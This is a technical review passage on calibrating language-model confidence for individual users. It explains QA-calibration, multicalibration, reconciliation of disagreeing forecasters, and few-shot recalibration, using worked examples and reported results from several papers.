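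Clustered calibration also made the ECE 4.6% worse on average on the tabular data, although log-loss improved. ECE can be lower for a less informative forecast, as it was for the dummy estimator that gave every answer 0.5. In an example from Lavi and colleagues, half of all cases have a 70% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 30% chance. Changing the forecast from 0.5 for every case to 0.6 for the first half and 0.4 for the second brings each forecast closer to the true probability, but raises the ECE from 0 to 0.1.

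### Evidence from chat models and written reasoning

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models partly because later training can damage calibration. They cite *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which measures calibration after converting each free-text answer to a short standard form, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. By their account, it found that base models can be well calibrated in this sense, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. Their own study covers only binary outcomes, such as right or wrong, and leaves open-ended answers for future work.

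There is evidence that chat and reasoning models are overconfident on some kinds of questions and underconfident on others, though it comes from question sets that the researchers chose in advance. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from a college admission test.

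Difficulty probably explains much of this pattern. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. To isolate this effect, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at death of a person of a given sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%.

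They measured difficulty by how far the best possible guess fell short of certainty. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 7 points on average in the models without built-in reasoning, but by less than 2 points in the reasoning models. All of these models are now more than a year old, but the result suggests that some hidden regions may just be groups of harder or easier questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's study does not rule out this possibility.

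Opposite errors can also occur within one subject and one level of confidence. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's written reasoning. They used a separate predictor, already calibrated by topic, to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Among the computer-security answers it rated at 70–80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictor looked calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the reasoning considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. These figures imply that the less accurate group made up about 39% of these answers.

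Across four question sets, correcting confidence for features of the reasoning as well as topic reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with correcting for topic alone. A predictor that is calibrated on computer security questions overall could therefore still give badly overconfident answers to a security analyst who asks mainly about ambiguous cases.

### From regions of questions to users

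Whether hidden regions harm a user depends on how her questions are spread across them. Suppose that, among answers at 0.8 confidence, 40% lie in a region where accuracy is 65%, 40% in a region where it is 95%, and the rest are calibrated. Overall accuracy is 80%. It is also 80% for any user whose questions have the same mix. If 60% of a user's answers come from the overconfident region and 20% from the underconfident one, her accuracy is

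0.6 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 74%.

If all her answers come from the overconfident region, it is 65%.

None of these studies recorded who asked which question, so none of them observed a user for whom the model was miscalibrated. Large regions make such users likely, because people's questions differ in subject and difficulty. But subjects were mixed across the regions on MMLU-Pro, so a user who asks only about chemistry may still ask questions from both overconfident and underconfident regions, and the model's errors in confidence may partly cancel. They are less likely to cancel for a user who consistently asks hard questions, if difficulty is what separates the regions.

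Benchmarks can also miss the regions that matter to a particular user. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that their method depends on the available graded answers and may overlook failures on underrepresented groups or in actual use. The night nurse's questions might mention a patient's other medicines and her ward's procedures, while MedMCQA contains multiple-choice exam questions. A field learned from those exam questions may be wrong for hers, even though both are about medicine.

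## Calibration within groups of questions

A developer can define groups of questions in advance, rather than search for miscalibrated regions, and correct the model's confidence within each group. How much this helps a single user depends on how the developer defines the groups and which questions the user asks within them.

### Two users who both see 0.8

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri et al., 2024) starts with an example of two users of the same model. The first asks about countries, and the model wrongly answers that Toronto is on Central European Time and that Hungary's currency is the lira, each with a confidence of 0.8. The second asks about politics and gets two right answers, also with a confidence of 0.8 each. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second. An evaluator who pools the four answers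 finds that half are right and calculates a gap of 0.3, which matches neither user's gap.

In the paper's second example, a model has population calibration but is miscalibrated within each of two groups of questions. It gives four answers, each with a confidence of 0.8. Their chances of being right are 0.6 and 0.7 in the first group, and 0.9 and 1.0 in the second. The average over all four is 0.8, which matches the confidence. But a user who asks only questions from the first group gets an accuracy of 0.65, and one who asks only from the second gets 0.95.

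QA-calibration requires the confidence to be right in each group separately. The developer chooses a function β that assigns every pair of a question Q and an answer A to one of finitely many cells. The model is QA-calibrated if, for every confidence p and every cell s,

E[Y | C = p, β(Q, A) = s] = p.

When there is only one cell, this is population calibration. The QA-calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy within each cell at each confidence level, averaged over all cells and levels. In the second example, the QA-calibration error is 0.15, while the ordinary calibration error is 0.

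The developer still has to choose the cells. Manggala and colleagues use DistilBERT to turn each question-answer pair into 768 numbers, then build a kd-tree, which splits all pairs at the median of the first number, splits each half at the median of the second, and so on. A tree of depth 7 has 128 cells of about equal size but uses only seven of the 768 numbers, so its measure of similarity is rather arbitrary. Some cells still make sense. In a tree built on the science questions of OpenBookQA, one cell seemed to be about water, another about animals, and a third seemed to contain questions with similar phrasing. Unlike the kernel neighbourhoods of local calibration, these cells have sharp boundaries, so two nearly identical questions can get different corrections.

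### Correcting the confidence in each cell

The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, QA binning, works in three steps:

1. Sort the graded answers into their cells.
2. Within each cell, divide the answers into bins by confidence, with at least b answers in each bin.
3. For a new answer, find its cell and bin, and replace its confidence with the accuracy measured there.

Manggala and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the new confidence is within ε of the true accuracy in every cell and every bin at once, where

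ε = √( ln(2N/(bα)) / (2(b − 1)) )

and N is the total number of graded answers. The bound is distribution-free as long as the developer fixes the cells in advance, so Manggala and colleagues build the tree on a separate fifth of the data.

For 1,000 graded answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Answers per bin, b | Most bins possible | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.08 |

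With 50 answers per bin, a corrected confidence of 0.8 guarantees only that the accuracy is above 0.55. With 300 per bin the guarantee is useful, but 1,000 answers then fill only three bins. The developer can use those bins for three cells with one confidence level each, or for three confidence levels with no separate cells.

Using more cells requires more data. For 128 cells with five bins each and ε = 0.1, the developer needs 474 answers per bin, or about 303,000 in total. If the developer instead makes each of a million users a cell with five bins, the same ε requires 922 answers per bin, or about 4,600 graded answers from every user. The requirement per bin grows slowly with the number of cells because N/b is inside a logarithm. But few users ask thousands of questions, and almost nobody grades the answers.

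The second algorithm helps small cells by letting them borrow information from the others. It first fits a regression that predicts the log-odds of a right answer in cell s from the confidence C:

(B₀ + U_s) + (B₁ + V_s) · C.

All cells share B₀ and B₁, while U_s and V_s are adjustments for cell s. Through partial pooling, the fit keeps these adjustments close to zero in cells with few answers and allows larger ones in cells with many.

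In a simplified version that works directly on accuracy, suppose overall accuracy is 80% and the accuracy of individual cells varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best weight on a cell's observed accuracy is then n/(n + 16), where n is the number of graded answers in the cell, and the remaining weight goes to overall accuracy. (The 16 is the variance of a single outcome, 0.8 × 0.2, divided by the variance between cells, 0.01.) If half of a cell's answers are right, the estimate is 65% for a cell with 16 answers and 53% for a cell with 160.

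The algorithm fits the regression on one half of the data, then applies QA binning to the other half, using the regression's predictions in place of the right-or-wrong labels. This reduces noise but weakens the guarantee. If the labels are wrong by up to ν on average, ε grows by ν, which here includes any error in the regression. This limit on the error has to hold within each cell, but the paper's definition of ν applies it only at each confidence level across all cells. The developer has to estimate ν from held-out answers.

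### How much the correction helped

Manggala and colleagues tested both algorithms on five sets of questions with two open models, Mistral and Gemma. Another language model, Llama 3.1, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer, so even plain QA binning had imperfect labels. When Mistral answered the academic questions of MMLU and stated its confidence as a number, the results were:

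| Correction | QA-calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.639 |
| Histogram binning, all answers together | 0.352 |
| Platt scaling, all answers together | 0.258 |
| QA binning | 0.197 |
| Hierarchical regression, then QA binning | 0.149 |

The first correction that ignores cells removes nearly half of the error, because Mistral was far too confident almost everywhere. Correcting each cell separately then removes much of the rest. The advantage over Platt scaling may be larger than the table shows. Platt scaling can output any value between 0 and 1, so an evaluator has to group nearby values to measure the error, and some of the error can cancel within a group.

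The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On OpenBookQA, the smallest set, the hierarchical method had an error of 0.232, compared with 0.282 for Platt scaling. On BigBench, when Gemma expressed its confidence by choosing from a list of phrases, plain QA binning (0.198) did worse than Platt scaling (0.180), but the hierarchical method (0.142) beat both.

An error of 0.149 is still large for someone who has to act on a single answer. Part of it must be noise, because the MMLU test set had only about 1,390 answers spread across all the cells and bins. But the error is measured within the same cells the method uses to correct confidence, so the figures show how well it calibrates confidence within those cells, which may not match a user's interests.

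The paper also measures how useful the confidence is for withholding doubtful answers. The measure is the accuracy of all answers above a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. On MMLU with Mistral, it was 0.255 without correction, 0.306 with the hierarchical method and 0.126 with Platt scaling. Manggala and colleagues take higher values as evidence that a method ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably. But the comparison is weak evidence about ranking, because Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged. Its value is probably low because few answers have enough confidence after the correction to pass the higher thresholds.

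### Overlapping groups and multicalibration

A partition puts each answer into exactly one cell, but questions have several relevant properties. A question about a toddler's dose of paracetamol concerns both medicine and children. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection and allows the groups to overlap.

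A developer can't simply correct each group in turn and stop, because correcting the answers about children also changes some of the answers about medicine. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe an algorithm, a variant of the one from 2018, that patches one violation at a time:

1. Round every confidence to a fixed grid.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, compute the gap Δ between accuracy and confidence, and the share μ of all answers that have this combination.
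3. If the average squared gap in every group is at most τ divided by the group's share of all answers, stop. Here τ is a tolerance that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise, take the combination with the largest μΔ², add Δ to the confidence of its answers, and return to step 1.

The process has to end because each patch improves the Brier score. Among the patched answers, the average of Y − C is Δ, so the average squared error falls by

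E[(C − Y)²] − E[(C + Δ − Y)²] = 2Δ · Δ − Δ² = Δ².

Each patch lowers the Brier score over all answers by μΔ², apart from a small effect of rounding. The score can't go below zero, so the number of patches is limited. Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of 4/τ² rounds.

Suppose the named groups are medicine and children, and a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. The questions divide equally among medicine for adults, medicine for children, other topics about children, and topics in neither group. The model is 80% accurate on each of these except medicine for children, where it is 50% accurate.

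| | Adult medicine | Children's medicine | Other questions about children | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After patching medicine at 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After patching children at 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After patching medicine at 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

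The first patch improves the overall Brier score but makes calibration worse for adult medicine. After two more patches, confidence is calibrated for adult medicine and even for children's medicine, which was not one of the named groups.

That outcome depends on the accuracies in the example. Suppose instead that accuracy is 95% on adult medicine and on non-medical questions about children, but 65% on children's medicine and on everything else. Accuracy is then 80% on medicine, 80% on children and 80% overall. A constant confidence of 0.80 is perfectly multicalibrated for these groups, so the algorithm stops immediately, although the confidence is off by 0.15 on every question. A parent who asks only about children's medicine sees 80% confidence on answers that are right 65% of the time.

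Small groups also get weaker protection. With τ = 0.0001, a group with 1% of all answers may have an average squared gap of 0.01, or a typical gap of about 0.1. To give the same protection to a group containing only one user among a million, the developer would have to set τ to 10⁻⁸. The bound on the number of rounds would then be 4 × 10¹⁶, and no realistic set of graded answers could support that many corrections.

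### Multicalibrated confidence for language models

Earlier uses of multicalibration mostly defined groups by attributes recorded in the data, such as age or sex, but chat prompts don't come with such attributes. Detommaso and colleagues group prompts either by clustering their embeddings or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge. They note that groups can also use information about the user if the system has it when it answers.

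The original algorithm tends to overfit because some combinations of group and confidence level contain very few graded answers. Detommaso and colleagues therefore patch larger sets, such as all answers in a group with confidence at or below some level. They shift and scale the log-odds of the confidence instead of adding a constant to the confidence itself, and stop when the Brier score on validation data no longer improves.

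One of their experiments comes close to the situation of a user whom no group describes. They formed groups from a language model's yes-or-no annotations, then measured the average squared calibration gap within each of 16 MMLU topics. The corrections never saw the topic labels. The paper reports each topic's gap averaged over four open models. Averaging these figures over the 16 topics, with equal weight for each, gives:

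| Correction | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.041 |
| Histogram binning without groups | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling of log-odds without groups | 0.027 |
| Modified multicalibration algorithm | 0.023 |

The modified algorithm was better than linear scaling on all 16 topics, but the differences were mostly small. Linear scaling, which uses no groups, achieved about 94% of the same improvement. The original algorithm did worse than both methods without groups, so overfitting can outweigh the benefit of using groups. The gain from groups was clearest on some individual topics, such as security, where the modified algorithm reduced the gap to 0.024, compared with 0.038 for linear scaling. On miscellaneous questions, however, the modified algorithm raised the gap from 0.026 without correction to 0.030.

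Better groups may help more. For example, Fedorova and colleagues later grouped questions by features of the written reasoning as well as by topic, but a developer can do this only for a model whose reasoning is visible.

### When a group guarantee reaches a user

Suppose the confidence is perfectly calibrated in every cell. Whether it is also calibrated for one user depends on which questions she asks within each cell. Let π(x) be the chance of a right answer for input x, whoever asks. Let P(x | s, p) be the distribution of everyone's inputs in cell s at confidence p, and P_u(x | s, p) the distribution of user u's inputs there. Group calibration means that

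Σ P(x | s, p) · π(x) = p.

The user's accuracy is the same sum with P_u in place of P. Subtracting one from the other gives

user's accuracy − p = Σ [P_u(x | s, p) − P(x | s, p)] · π(x).

This is zero if, within the cell and at that confidence, the user's questions follow the same distribution as everyone's. How she divides her questions among the cells doesn't matter. If she asks only about tax law, answers given with 0.8 confidence will still be right 80% of the time, as long as her tax questions are typical. With only population calibration, her whole mix of subjects would have to be typical at each confidence level.

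The difference is also zero if every question in the cell at that confidence has the same chance of a right answer, because the accuracy is then the same for any selection of questions. But this condition is individual calibration within the cell, which the developer can't confirm. Without knowing π, the developer can be sure that the guarantee holds for the user only if the two distributions match.

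If the user's distribution of questions within the cell only approximately matches everyone's, her accuracy differs from p by at most t · r. Here t is the share of her questions in the cell that would have to change for the two distributions to match, and r is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy in the cell at that confidence. For example, if t = 0.2 and r = 0.5, her accuracy differs from p by at most 0.10.

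The night nurse shows how the condition can fail. Suppose drug doses form one cell, and 80% of the questions in it at 0.9 confidence concern adults, with an accuracy of 94%. The other 20% concern newborns, with an accuracy of 74%. The cell is perfectly calibrated:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.90.

If the nurse works on a neonatal ward and 90% of her dose questions concern newborns, her accuracy is

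0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.76.

She gets a wrong answer about one time in four, although the confidence suggests one in ten. A separate cell for drug doses doesn't help her, because her questions about drug doses differ from other people's.

The developer could put questions about newborn doses in their own cell. The corrected confidence there would be 0.74, which is right for the nurse if her questions about newborns are typical. If she mostly asks about one rarely used antibiotic, the same problem recurs within the smaller cell. Each further split also needs several hundred more graded answers for a useful guarantee.

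The developer can look for such mismatches without grading any answers. If a classifier can easily tell a user's questions from other people's questions in the same cell, her distribution differs from theirs. This is only a warning, since the difference may have nothing to do with accuracy. For example, a nurse's questions may be easy to identify because she writes in Portuguese, even though the model answers them as accurately as the others.

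For overlapping groups, the condition is broader. Let w(x) be how many times as often the user asks x as the population does, among questions with confidence p. Multicalibration makes the average of Y − p zero in each group at that confidence, so any weighted sum of these averages is zero too. The confidence is therefore calibrated for the user if w(x) is a weighted sum of group memberships, even if she isn't a group herself. In the example with four kinds of questions, someone who asks only about medicine, with the usual mix of adults and children, has a w of 2 on medicine and 0 elsewhere. The parent who asks only about children's medicines has a w of 4 on that quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest. No weighted sum of "everyone", "medicine" and "children" equals the parent's w, so multicalibration for those groups doesn't guarantee calibration for the parent.

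### Two models that disagree about one answer

The same answer can get different confidences depending on how questions are grouped. In the earlier example of a rare drug's dose, one developer might correct by subject and get 0.9, while another corrects by rarity and gets 0.6. Both sets of confidences may be calibrated within all the groups used to correct them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that even two multicalibrated models can disagree about many individuals while fitting the same data equally well. They show how to use such a disagreement to improve at least one of the models.

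Their algorithm, Reconcile, compares two models on fresh graded data:

1. Find the answers on which the two confidences differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share δ of all answers, stop.
2. Split these answers into those where the first model's confidence is higher and those where the second's is. One of the two parts contains at least δ/2 of all answers.
3. In that part, the models' average confidences differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the actual accuracy.
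4. Choose the part and the model with the largest μΔ², as in multicalibration, and shift that model's confidence by Δ. Then start again.

By the earlier calculation, each shift lowers one model's Brier score by at least (δ/2) · (ε/2)² = δε²/8, or half that once the algorithm rounds its corrections. The process therefore ends. At that point, both models are at least as accurate as before and nearly agree on all but a share δ of the answers. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and initial Brier scores of 0.2, the process takes at most 12,800 rounds.

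Reconcile can find groups that nobody specified. In the example where a constant confidence of 0.80 was multicalibrated but always off by 0.15, suppose a second model gives 0.95 on adult medicine and on other questions about children, and 0.65 on the rest. The models disagree on every question. Where the second is higher, 95% of the answers are right, so the algorithm raises the first model's confidence to 0.95. Where the second is lower, it lowers the first model's confidence to 0.65. Both models' confidence then matches the accuracy of the answers on every kind of question, including children's medicines.

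The number of graded answers required is on the order of 1/(δ³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is 800,000, compared with 2,000 for measuring the accuracy of a single group that makes up 5% of questions. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how much information each input contains, but it is still large for a developer who has to pay people to grade answers.

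The models can agree and still be wrong. If both had started by predicting 0.80 for every question, they would have agreed from the start, and the algorithm would have changed nothing. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that outcome data can't distinguish a chance process from a fixed one. Each correction reduces a model's error, but the corrections stop when the models agree, which may be long before either is individually calibrated.

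Reconcile does rule out lasting, widespread disagreement between two equally accurate models that nobody can improve. Such disagreement can persist when developers insist on a restricted type of model, such as a small decision tree. Reconcile avoids this because the corrected models don't have to keep their original form.

Roth and colleagues imagine a person named Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The researchers can say nothing about his true probability, but they argue that because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favorable to Kasey. A chat service could similarly show the lower of two confidences, or advise the user to check the answer elsewhere.

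In a chat service, however, the 1% is a share of all questions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that these are spread evenly across users. With a million equally active users, the 1% could include every question from 10,000 of them. Roth and colleagues prove that the models' average confidences on any set of questions differ by at most δ/m + ε, where m is the set's share of all questions. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.10 for a set containing a fifth of all questions. For a single user out of the million, the bound is far above 1, so it allows any amount of disagreement.

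Roth and colleagues also propose "contestable" models, which let outsiders challenge a forecast. A challenger names a group on which she believes the model is wrong, and the model's owner checks the claim against a fixed set of graded data. If the group is large enough and the error is substantial, the owner corrects the model. The number of challenges one dataset can handle grows exponentially with its size. A nurses' association could contest the model's confidence on questions about newborn doses. But if a single nurse challenged it on only her own questions, the owner would reject the challenge because the group is too small, even if most of the answers she received with 0.9 confidence were wrong.

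## Adjusting confidence from a user's first questions

Correcting confidence by group helps a user only if a chat service can identify which groups her questions belong to, and it usually can't when a session starts. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) propose inferring the groups from her first few questions, without anyone grading the answers she receives. If the questions are about abstract algebra, a second model predicts how reliable the first model's confidence is on that subject, and the service adjusts the confidence for the rest of the session.

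### How much calibration differs between subjects

Adjusting confidence from a user's first questions can only help if a model's calibration differs between subjects. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, a Meta model from 2023, on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on all subjects combined than on most single subjects. For example, five subjects had an ECE of 0.02 when combined, but each had a higher ECE on its own, up to about 0.07 for virology. They conclude that overconfidence on some subjects cancels underconfidence on others.

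Some of this difference is probably noise, because random errors raise ECE more in small samples. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, or roughly 250 per subject. With ten equal-sized bins and 70% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.01 on 14,000 questions and about 0.07 on 250. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the small samples make some of their MMLU curves jagged, but report that larger samples from XNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, confirm the finding.

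A newer model shows much larger differences. *I-CALM* (2026) includes a test of GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, using five wordings of the prompt. The ranges below cover all five wordings:

| Subject | Questions | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 844 | 24–26% | 0.10–0.12 |
| Biology | 717 | 19–20% | 0.12–0.14 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 26–28% | 0.20–0.23 |
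| Physics | 1,299 | 37–38% | 0.29–0.31 |
| Law | 1,101 | 61% | 0.44–0.47 |
| Engineering | 969 | 57–61% | 0.47–0.49 |

These gaps are far too large to be noise. Difficulty explains much of the pattern, since ECE is highest on the subjects with the most wrong answers. But the model's ECE is about twice as high in mathematics as in economics, even though it makes almost as many mistakes in economics.

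With the first wording, the average ECE over all nine subjects, weighted by the number of questions, is 0.28. If all of this error were overconfidence and a developer lowered every confidence by 0.28, the model's confidence would still be about 0.19 too high on a law student's questions but would be about 0.17 too low on an economics student's. A correction that depended on the subject could help both students.

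Errors on different questions may cancel less in recent models than they did in LLaMA-65B. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that combine text and images, and found all of them overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, and its ECE was only slightly larger, at 0.108, so nearly all of its measured miscalibration must be overconfidence. For such a model, calibration would then differ between users mainly in how overconfident the answers are.

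### From twenty questions to a precision curve

Li and colleagues define a slice as a narrow part of the question distribution, such as one subject or a mixture of a few. Their recalibrator takes k questions from a slice and predicts its precision curve, which gives the share of answers above each confidence threshold that are right. For example, a precision of 0.8 at a threshold of 0.5 means that 80% of the answers with confidence above 0.5 are right.

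Predicting a precision curve has advantages over predicting a calibration curve, which gives the accuracy at each level of confidence. To draw a calibration curve, the developer has to sort answers into bins, and the number and type of bins affect its shape and can hide miscalibration. A precision curve needs no bins, and the developer can convert it into a calibration curve with any choice of bins, while the reverse conversion loses information.

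To train the recalibrator, Li and colleagues build artificial slices from graded questions whose subjects are known:

1. Draw the number of subjects m from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.2, which gives five subjects on average.
2. Choose m subjects at random and draw their weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, so that every way of dividing the slice among them is equally likely. One slice might be 80% biology and 20% history.
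3. Sample graded questions from this mixture and compute the language model's true precision curve on them.
4. Give the recalibrator k questions from the slice without their answers, and train it to predict the curve.

The recalibrator is a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. It predicts the precision at ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, and interpolates linearly between them. The loss at each threshold is the squared difference between predicted and true precision, multiplied by 5 if the prediction is too high. Li and colleagues penalise overestimates more because these lead a service to show answers it should have withheld.

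This loss makes the predictions deliberately cautious. Suppose that, given the k questions, the true precision is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. An ordinary squared loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, but this one is lowest at (5 × 0.7 + 0.9)/6 = 0.73. (The paper describes the predicted curves as tending to lie above the true ones, but this is probably a slip, because the loss pushes them below.)

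A service can use the curve directly to choose a threshold. If it wants 90% of the answers it shows to be right, it finds the confidence above which the predicted precision is 0.9 and withholds everything below. To adjust individual confidences instead, it converts the curve. Let n(c) be the number of answers with confidence above c. The accuracy of the answers with confidence between l and r is

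(prec(l) · n(l) − prec(r) · n(r)) / (n(l) − n(r)).

Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.7, with a precision of 0.80, so 80 are right. Of these, 60 have confidence above 0.8, with a precision of 0.90, so 54 are right. The other 40 answers then have an accuracy of (80 − 54)/40 = 0.65, and the service changes their confidence to 0.65. A weakness of thresholds is that a service aiming for 80% precision would show all 100 answers, even though an answer from this lower group has only a 65% chance of being right.

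Underestimating the precision above a threshold can also make the converted confidence below it too high. For example, if the recalibrator underestimates the precision above 0.8 as 0.87, the formula gives (80 − 52.2)/40 = 0.70 for the 40 answers below. The counts n(c) add further error because, at the start of a session, the service has seen only a few of the user's questions and has to estimate how her confidences will be distributed.

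### Results on artificial users

Li and colleagues trained on 20,000 slices and tested on 2,000 others, with 20 questions per slice. For PaLM2-Large, a Google model from 2023, on MMLU with a target precision of 0.90, the results were:

| Source of the precision curve | Slices that met the target | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All training questions pooled | 64% | 0.88 |
| Average of the subjects' curves | 78% | 0.84 |
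| The slice's 20 questions, with labels ("Empirical") | 47% | 0.86 |
| Few-shot recalibrator | 85% | 0.80 |
| True curve of the slice | 100% | 0.85 |

Recall falls as a method withholds more right answers. The Empirical baseline did worst although it was the only practical method given labels for which of the 20 answers were right. Twenty answers are too few to measure precision well. If the true accuracy is 85%, about 40% of samples of 20 will be at least 90% right. But 20 labelled examples can help a model trained on many other tasks. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, trained such a calibrator, which reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's average ECE from 12.2% to 4.5% on tasks not used to train the calibrator.

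Most of the few-shot recalibrator's 21-point lead over the pooled curve came from caution rather than from what it learned from the questions. When trained with an ordinary squared loss, it met the target on only 68% of slices. A developer could also make the pooled curve more cautious by aiming for a higher precision than required. The average of the subjects' curves, which ignores the user's questions, met the target on 78% of slices and had higher recall than the recalibrator. For the smaller LLaMA-30B, this average met the target on 72% of slices, compared with the recalibrator's 68%.

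The ECE results are better evidence that the questions help, because ECE penalises errors in both directions:

| Model and data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Pooled curve | Few-shot recalibrator | True curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.016 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

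On MMLU, the recalibrator achieved on average a little under a fifth of the improvement that the true curve would have allowed for PaLM2-Large, and a little over a third for LLaMA-65B. But recalibration increased ECE on 38% of the MMLU slices for PaLM2-Large and on 16% for LLaMA-65B. If each slice were a user, those users would have been better off with the original confidence.

The benefit for decisions was also small. Li and colleagues let the system withhold answers, with a penalty of 0.4 for each withheld answer and 1 for each wrong one. On MMLU, PaLM2-Large's average penalty per question was 0.157 with the recalibrator, 0.169 with the pooled curve and 0.150 with the true curve. Compared with the pooled curve, the recalibrator lowered the total penalty over 100 questions by slightly more than the penalty for one wrong answer.

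With only five questions per slice, the recalibrator still met the 0.90 target on 81% of the MMLU slices, compared with 85% with 20 questions. Needing fewer questions is useful because many users will ask fewer than 20 in a session, and the service can't use the adjustment until it has received enough questions. The small difference also suggests that the recalibrator mostly needs to identify the topic, for which a handful of questions is often enough.

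### Whether real users resemble the slices

The training and test slices are random mixtures of the same subjects, with each slice's questions drawn independently. The results therefore show that the recalibrator can handle new mixtures of familiar subjects. A real user may start with a few questions about chemistry homework and then ask about a rental contract, and her first questions would be a poor guide to the later ones. Some of her questions may also fall outside every subject in the training data.

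Li and colleagues tested new domains on XNLI, where a domain is one of ten genres in one of fifteen languages. They left ten of the 150 domains out of training and built test slices from those alone. The recalibrator met the 0.90 target on 74% of these slices, compared with 63% for the pooled curve. Its ECE was only slightly lower (0.049 compared with 0.052), and the pooled curve had the lower ECE on 45% of slices. Each new domain also shared its genre with at least five domains in the training data, so the new domains were not very different from those used in training. Li and colleagues report no such test for MMLU, where an unseen subject could differ much more from the others.

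There is some evidence that results on one subject are a poor substitute for results on a related one. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, measured how well the stated confidence of 33 models separates right from wrong MMLU answers. He sorted the subjects into six groups, such as natural science and formal reasoning. Across models, results for two subjects from the same group were no more closely correlated than results for subjects from different groups. These results measure how well confidence ranks answers, not calibration, but a precision curve also depends on ranking. If confidence can't separate right from wrong answers on a subject, the service can't raise precision to its target there by withholding the less confident answers.

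Even a user who asks only about familiar subjects may differ from the slices. Suppose two students both ask only about chemistry. Among answers at 0.8 confidence, the model is right on 90% of questions about textbook facts and 60% of calculations. The graded chemistry questions contain equal numbers of both, so their accuracy at that confidence is 75%. One student asks 80% facts and 20% calculations, and the other asks the reverse. Their accuracies are

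0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%.

A recalibrator that adjusts only for the subject changes the confidence to 0.75 for both students. This matches the model's average accuracy across the two, but it is 0.09 too low for one student and 0.09 too high for the other.

The recalibrator receives the full text of the questions, so it could in principle detect that a student asks mostly for calculations, but its training does little to teach it to. All the chemistry-only training slices have about the same mix of facts and calculations, so they have nearly the same precision curve, even when a batch drawn from one happens to contain unusually many calculations. The developer could fix this by also building slices that differ in difficulty or question type within a subject. Differences within a subject can be large, as Fedorova and colleagues found for computer-security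 answers.

Better slices won't help if two users differ in a way that doesn't show in their questions. Suppose two programmers ask the same questions about a software library without mentioning which version they use. One uses an older version, for which 90% of the model's answers at 0.8 confidence are right, and the other uses a version released after the model was trained, for which 60% are right. The model can't distinguish the two programmers from their unlabelled questions, however many they ask.

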